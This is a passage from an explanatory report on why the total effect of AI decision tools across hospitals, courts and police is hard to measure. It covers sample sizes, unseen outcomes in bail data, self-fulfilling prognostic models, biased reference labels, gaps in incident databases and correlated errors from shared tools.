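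The method is slow and expensive. Morey and colleagues are developing software to make it easier, so they have an interest in its success. Nearly all of their participants were students, who may follow an AI more readily than experienced nurses do. The reweighting also assumes that staff respond to a bad estimate in the same way whether they see one every day or once a year. Nobody has yet checked this by testing the same staff before they start using a tool and again several months later.

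## Why is the total effect across hospitals, courts and police so hard to measure or forecast?

A careful trial can show how one AI tool changes experts' decisions in one place. A national total would require the same knowledge about every place that uses such a tool. Even a rough forecast of the harm multiplies four quantities:

harm = number of uses × share of uses with wrong advice × share of wrong advice that overturns a right decision × average harm when that happens

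Suppose the estimate of each of the four quantities is typically off by a factor of two. The forecast will typically be off by a factor of four if the errors are unrelated, and by a factor of 16 if they all push the forecast in the same direction. The benefits have to be estimated in a similar way, and the net effect is the difference between two uncertain numbers, so it may be unclear even whether it is positive or negative.

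For most medical AI tools, nobody has measured the effect on patient outcomes. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, looked for trials of every AI device that the FDA had cleared or approved by December 2025. Only 34 of the 1,357 had links to registered prospective trials, and only three had studies of outcomes such as death, illness or readmission to hospital. The search may have missed some trials, but even if it missed many times more outcome studies than it found, most devices would still have none.

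### Small effects on many people

Suppose a tool raises the share of patients with a missed diagnosis from 0.5% to 0.6%. If doctors use it for 10 million patients a year, they will miss 10,000 more diagnoses. But a hospital with 5,000 of those patients will miss about 30 instead of 25, and chance alone often produces a difference that large.

The number of patients needed to detect such a difference is roughly:

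patients per group = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, and 7.85 comes from the usual standards of an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% significance level. The study would need about 86,000 patients with the tool and 86,000 without it, more than most single hospitals could supply. Detecting a rise half as large, from 0.5% to 0.55%, would take about 328,000 per group. Detecting a 20% rise in interval cancers, which are rarer, from the rate in MASAI's comparison group would take about 245,000 women per group, more than four times as many as that trial had.

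These figures assume that researchers can randomise individual patients. If they have to randomise whole hospitals because colleagues influence one another, they need more patients, since patients in the same hospital tend to have similar outcomes. With 1,000 patients per hospital, even a correlation of 0.001 between outcomes in the same hospital doubles the number of patients needed, which means about 172 hospitals in each group.

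Patients are unlikely to report the problem either. Each of the 10,000 has what looks like an ordinary missed diagnosis, and many would have had one anyway. In *Good intentions, unintended consequences*, Rostami-Tabar, Greene and colleagues (2025) suggest that harm from business and government forecasts goes unexamined partly because no one person has enough reason to speak out when the harm is spread across many people. The same probably applies to these patients.

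### Outcomes that nobody sees

The sample-size calculation assumes that researchers can count the missed cases. Often they can't, because the decision determines whether anyone sees the outcome. This is the selective labels problem, which also arose in the Dane County bail trial. If a patient sent home with an undiagnosed blood clot later goes to another hospital or dies at home, the first hospital may never learn that its doctor missed the clot.

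D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes a company that made small loans. When a loan officer had approved a loan that the software would have refused, the company could check the repayment records to see who was right. It couldn't do this when the officer had refused a loan that the software would have approved, because there was no loan to repay.

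The same gap can leave a court unable to tell whether a tool is better than its judges. Suppose judges jail 200 of 1,000 defendants, and the tool would have released 100 of them. The court's records can't show how many of those 100 would have missed court if released, so following the tool could have done anything from causing 100 wrong releases to preventing 100 needless detentions.

Developers face this gap too, because a tool is trained on recorded outcomes. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (Steging and Zbiegień, 2026) used 90,732 Pennsylvania cases to train models that predict which defendants will miss court. Only 0.01% of defendants denied bail had failed to appear, because the rest were in jail. A model trained on those records without correction predicts that the people judges considered riskiest are extremely likely to appear in court.

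Steging and Zbiegień tried five ways of handling the unseen outcomes of detained defendants. One assumed that every detained defendant would have appeared in court, and another that none would. The others left these cases out, gave extra weight to released defendants whose cases resembled them, or copied outcomes from similar released defendants. The choice of method changed the predictions more than the choice among three types of model did. Yet on cases with known outcomes, the methods scored almost the same, between 9.8 and 11.5 on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 100 is perfect. A defendant's risk score can therefore depend heavily on an assumption that nobody can check.

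Forecasts of what a tool could achieve also rely on such assumptions. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 2018 simulation by Kleinberg and colleagues in which an algorithm's bail decisions could have reduced crime by up to 24.7% or jailing by up to 41.9%. Crime here mainly meant missed court dates. Like Angelova and colleagues, the researchers filled in the unseen outcomes by comparing strict and lenient judges. But they simulated a court that followed the algorithm, while real judges override their tools and most courts use simpler tools than the simulated algorithm. Risk scores have had modest measured effects in court at most, so even a good estimate of an algorithm's potential can fail to predict what happens when judges get its advice.

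Even for people whom judges release, the records, like the COMPAS data, show arrests rather than crimes. Missed court dates are a more reliable outcome because courts observe them directly.

### Predictions that bring about their own outcome

Sometimes the outcome is visible, but the prediction helped cause it. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) proved in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* that a model can harm patients while its accuracy stays the same or improves.

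Their main example is a hypothetical hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer, because the treatment has side effects. It builds a model to predict who will survive for six months and reserves treatment for those with the best prospects. The model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours will die sooner, so the hospital stops giving them radiotherapy. But these patients benefited most from it, because fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy. Without it they die even sooner, which makes the model look better at predicting who will survive for six months.

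For example, suppose there are 100 patients with each type of tumour, and radiotherapy prolongs life only for those with the fast-growing type. For comparison, suppose a second model sorts 200 other patients into two equal groups, at high and low risk of a heart attack, and doctors start giving the high-risk group a drug that halves their risk.

| | Before doctors use the model | After |
|---|---|---|
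| Cancer: alive at six months, slow-growing tumours | 70% | 70% |
| Cancer: alive at six months, fast-growing tumours | 50% | 30% |
| Cancer model's area under the curve | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Heart attacks, high-risk patients | 30% | 15% |
| Heart attacks, low-risk patients | 10% | 10% |
| Heart model's area under the curve | 0.66 | 0.56 |

The cancer model leads to 20 more deaths within six months but looks more accurate than before, while the heart model prevents 15 heart attacks but looks less accurate. A hospital that monitored only the area under the curve would therefore keep the cancer model and drop the heart model.

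Checking predicted probabilities against actual outcomes doesn't solve this problem. Van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that, in the setting they analysed, a model whose probabilities are correct both before and after doctors start using it has changed no outcomes and is useless for choosing treatments.

The proofs cover a simple case, with one yes-or-no treatment, one yes-or-no patient characteristic and an earlier policy of treating everyone or no one. They show that this kind of harm is possible, but not that it has happened to real patients. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study suggesting potential patient harms*, Ian Simpson, a professor of biomedical informatics, said in 2025 that the NHS did not yet use such models widely. He thought the problem was less acute for diagnostic tools, whose misses and false alarms regulators already examine.

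But doctors' own predictions can have the same effect. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* (Mertens, King and colleagues, 2021) discusses coma patients whose doctors expect a poor outcome and therefore withdraw life support. The patients die, as predicted, so nobody can tell whether the predictions were right.

An AI model could repeat such a mistake across many hospitals. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical rule that denies a form of life support to anyone with a predicted survival chance below 10%. If the treatment later improves, the records won't show that these patients could now benefit, because none of them receives it. Doctors who override the rule and treat some of them would supply the missing evidence, so a model's mistakes may be harder to discover the more closely experts follow it.

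*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests, as one remedy, giving less weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced. This works only if the records identify those outcomes.

### When AI helps to write the answer key

Researchers often have no definitive outcome to check a tool against, so they compare it with experts' opinions or hospital records. If staff made those records with the tool's help, the test partly compares the tool with itself.

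Suppose 1,000 women have cancer and a tool finds 900 of them. Radiologists confirm all 900 and spot 40 of the 100 it missed. If nobody discovers the other 60, the records contain 940 cancers and the tool's sensitivity appears to be 95.7% instead of 90%. If the radiologists come to rely on the tool and spot only 20 of the cancers it missed, the records contain 920 cancers and its apparent sensitivity rises to 97.8%, even though the tool hasn't changed and the radiologists find fewer cancers.

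In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026) tested how far an AI model's apparent benefit depends on who supplied the "right" answers. Fifty-one Hungarian high-school students looked for arthritis in 50 knee X-rays, once alone and once with a deliberately imperfect model. The X-rays came from a public collection, and the model had learned from that collection's labels on other images.

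The model raised the students' accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3%, a statistically significant gain, when their answers were scored against the collection's labels. A radiologist and two trainees then graded the 50 X-rays without seeing those labels or the model's answers, and considered 23 too uncertain to classify. When the students' answers on the other 27 were scored against the panel's grades, accuracy rose only from 78.4% to 80.8%, and that gain was not statistically significant in the main analysis.

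Measured against the collection's labels, seeing the model's answer produced a net 125 corrections, but 90 of these were on the 23 X-rays that the panel couldn't classify. On those X-rays, the model's answers moved students towards labels that may not have been medically correct.

The panel wasn't necessarily closer to the truth, since its members often disagreed before they discussed the cases. There is no sign that AI had influenced either set of answers, so this was not the kind of contamination described in the cancer example. The experiment shows that a model can look more useful when its evaluators use labels from the same source as its training data. Studies of different hospitals may each use a different reference, so their results could differ even if the AI helped equally in each hospital.

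### What the incident records leave out

Another way to estimate the total would be to count reported failures. The AI Incident Database is a public collection of reports of AI systems allegedly causing harm or nearly doing so. Its editors don't independently verify every claim. The database is useful for learning what can go wrong, but not for estimating how often it does.

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) explains why AI incident databases can miss harms, by listing six stages that an incident has to pass before it is included. The harm has to be detectable, and someone has to recognise it as an AI failure. A record has to exist and reach somebody who reports it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the report has to meet the database's definition of an incident.

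Differences in the chance of passing each stage compound. If a dramatic incident has a 90% chance of passing each of the six stages, 53% of such incidents will reach the database. If one that is hard to notice has a 30% chance, fewer than one in 1,000 will. A wrongful arrest after a false face match can pass every stage, because the innocent person knows something went wrong and may sue. If an AI tool misses a tumour and the radiologist then overlooks it too, the incident may fail at the second stage, because it looks like any other missed tumour.

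News coverage also distorts the record of AI harms. According to *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), only a very small fraction of the incidents in the media reach the AI Incident Database, almost all from reports in English. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of incidents involving children, notes that harms that build up slowly rarely produce a single event to report. For the same reason, a gradual loss of skill among doctors would probably never be reported as an incident.

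The number of entries is also a poor measure of how many people were affected. The database lists the bias in British police face recognition searches as a single incident, though police run thousands of these searches every month.

Medical devices have a more formal reporting system. US manufacturers and hospitals must report deaths, serious injuries and dangerous malfunctions to the FDA, which publishes the reports in a database called MAUDE. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) found 943 reports about AI devices from 2010 to 2023. Two products, a system that identifies microbes and a blood-sugar monitor, accounted for 594 of those reports. These products may be no worse than others. They may be used more often, which the database doesn't record, or their makers may be more diligent about reporting.

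None of the 943 reports included the location of the event, and 73% left out whether the person reporting it was a health professional. According to the reports, neither of the two recorded deaths was related to the device. In another case, a patient whose heart analysis had been negative later developed serious chest pain, and a CT scan showed that the first result was wrong. The company found that its analyst, not the software, had made the mistake, but the report still counts as an injury involving an AI device.

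Some AI errors don't fit this system. Babic and colleagues point out that one healthy patient can't show that a tool was wrong to report an 80% chance of disease. If the tool gives the same 80% to 100 patients and only 30 are ill, its estimate is far too high, but reports on individual patients won't reveal the error. The database also doesn't track how people use a tool's output, such as whether a doctor followed wrong advice or a whole department has learned to ignore a useless tool.

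A lack of reports is weak evidence of safety. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, searched for 903 AI devices in the FDA's MAUDE database and in safety notices from 18 European countries. They found no entry for 826 of them, including 22 of the 43 that had been recalled. The search may have missed entries filed under other names, but these sources seem to have had no reports on roughly half of the devices that were later recalled.

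Counting the reports that do exist can understate the number of events. Kenner (2026), in *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm*, describes a study in *The BMJ* of reports that combine several events. In 11% of them, the manufacturer wrongly stated that the report covered only one event, which left nearly 12,000 events out of the count. The study covers medical devices in general, so it doesn't show how many of the uncounted events involved AI.

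Face-recognition records can be better, because police sometimes note what officers did after an alert. The Telegraph's *Facial recognition cameras ‘more likely to wrongly flag black and Asian people’* (2025) reports that the Metropolitan Police's system raised 10 false alerts from 3.1 million images. Officers dismissed four without approaching anyone. In the other six cases, they spoke to the person for less than five minutes and took no further action.

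The police describe this as an error rate of 0.0003%. That figure is the number of false alerts divided by the number of all images, nearly all of which presumably showed people the police weren't looking for. But an officer who gets an alert needs to know what share of alerts are wrong. The article gives no number for wanted people the cameras missed, and the police usually have no way to count them.

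Eight of the 10 false alerts were for people who were black or from another ethnic minority. If half the people in the images were from minorities, chance alone would produce eight or more such alerts out of 10 about 5% of the time. Nobody can tell how much of the imbalance comes from the software without knowing the ethnic mix of the people who passed the cameras.

### When many institutions share the same mistakes

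Many institutions use the same software, so their errors may be related and less likely to cancel out, which makes the total effect harder to forecast. Hundreds of US hospitals installed one sepsis model, and British police forces search one national database with one algorithm.

Suppose 100 hospitals each have a 10% chance that a software update will cause 50 extra missed diagnoses. If they all use different tools, the expected total is 500, and it will usually be between about 200 and 800. If they all use the same tool, the expected total is still 500, but the actual total will be either zero or 5,000. Nine out of ten updates will cause no harm, so a forecast based on a few uneventful years could be badly wrong.

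Shared tools also change who is affected by errors. Suppose a patient with a faint tumour gets opinions from three hospitals, each with a tool that misses 10% of such tumours and doctors who catch 40% of those misses. If all the errors are unrelated, all three hospitals will miss the tumour in about one patient in 4,600. If the hospitals use the same tool and it misses the same tumours every time, but the doctors' errors are still unrelated, all three will miss it in about one patient in 46. The total number of misses is the same in both cases, so counting errors won't show that more patients are missed repeatedly when hospitals share a tool.

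In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed mathematically that competing employers can make worse hires overall when they all rank applicants with the same algorithm, even if it is more accurate than any one employer's own judgement. Courts and hospitals don't compete for the best defendants or patients, so the result doesn't carry over to them directly.

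*Picking on the Same Person* (2022), by Bommasani and colleagues, is closer to the hospital example. It compares how often all the systems fail the same person with how often they would if their failures were unrelated. Systems that shared training data were more likely to fail the same people.

AI tools bought from different companies may still make the same mistakes. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when different companies had built them. The test used multiple-choice questions, not medical decisions, but Zöller and colleagues found a similar pattern when models diagnosed written cases.

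When a hundred hospitals use the same tool, a fault too rare for one of them to notice may be obvious in their combined records, and the developer can correct it everywhere at once. This only works if the hospitals record their results in the same way and share them.

### Why the effects don't add up to one number

Combining the effects across hospitals, courts and police into a single total requires a value judgement, even if every effect is measured perfectly. Suppose AI prevents 100 missed cancers and causes 1,500 needless detentions. The total effect is good only if preventing one missed cancer matters more than avoiding 15 needless detentions.

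Different errors also harm different people. D'Amour points out that when a lender approves a loan that the borrower can't repay, the lender loses money and knows it. When it refuses someone who would have repaid, the applicant bears most of the cost and the lender never sees the mistake. Similarly, a crime committed by a released defendant may make the news, but court statistics don't record which jailed defendants would have done nothing wrong if released. An institution that counts only the harm it can see will therefore undercount false alarms.

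Results don't transfer easily between institutions in the same sector either, because institutions choose different thresholds. A study of a police force that uses a strict threshold is little help in predicting the effects at a force that uses a looser one to get more leads.

The care available without AI also differs between settings. In European breast screening, AI is compared with two radiologists, while in the Kenyan trial it assisted a clinical officer who might have no senior doctor to consult. A tool of the same accuracy could easily do more good in the second setting, so an average of the two effects wouldn't describe either.

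An error at one institution can enter the data that another uses. An arrest after a false face match may add to a person's police record, and a bail tool that uses the record may produce a higher risk score. A study of the police would count the arrest, but a study of the court might treat the higher score as correct.

### Where measurement has worked

These obstacles are much smaller in some settings than in others. Breast screening programmes record whom they screened and when, and follow-up or cancer registries can pick up tumours that doctors diagnose later. Misses that would go unnoticed in an emergency department therefore tend to be found. This made it possible to compare interval cancers in MASAI and detection rates in routine care in PRAIM.

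Randomisation can help even when some outcomes cannot be observed, as in the Dane County bail trial. D'Amour explains that to tell whether experts' errors became more or less harmful overall, people also have to decide how bad a false alarm is compared with a miss.

When randomising patients is impractical, institutions can introduce a tool at different dates and use those still waiting as a comparison. Suppose ten hospitals start using a tool in January and their rate of missed diagnoses rises from 0.50% to 0.58%, while the rate in ten hospitals still waiting rises from 0.50% to 0.53%. The tool's estimated effect is the difference between the two increases, 0.05 percentage points. A before-and-after comparison of only the hospitals using the tool would have given 0.08.

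Fenton and colleagues similarly compared US clinics that adopted computer-aided detection software during their 2007 study with clinics that didn't. Their unfavourable result was persuasive partly because it came from ordinary practice. But clinics that choose to adopt a tool may differ from those that don't, so the comparison is stronger if the order of adoption is random. Once every institution has the tool, the comparison is no longer possible, because no group remains to show what would have happened without it.
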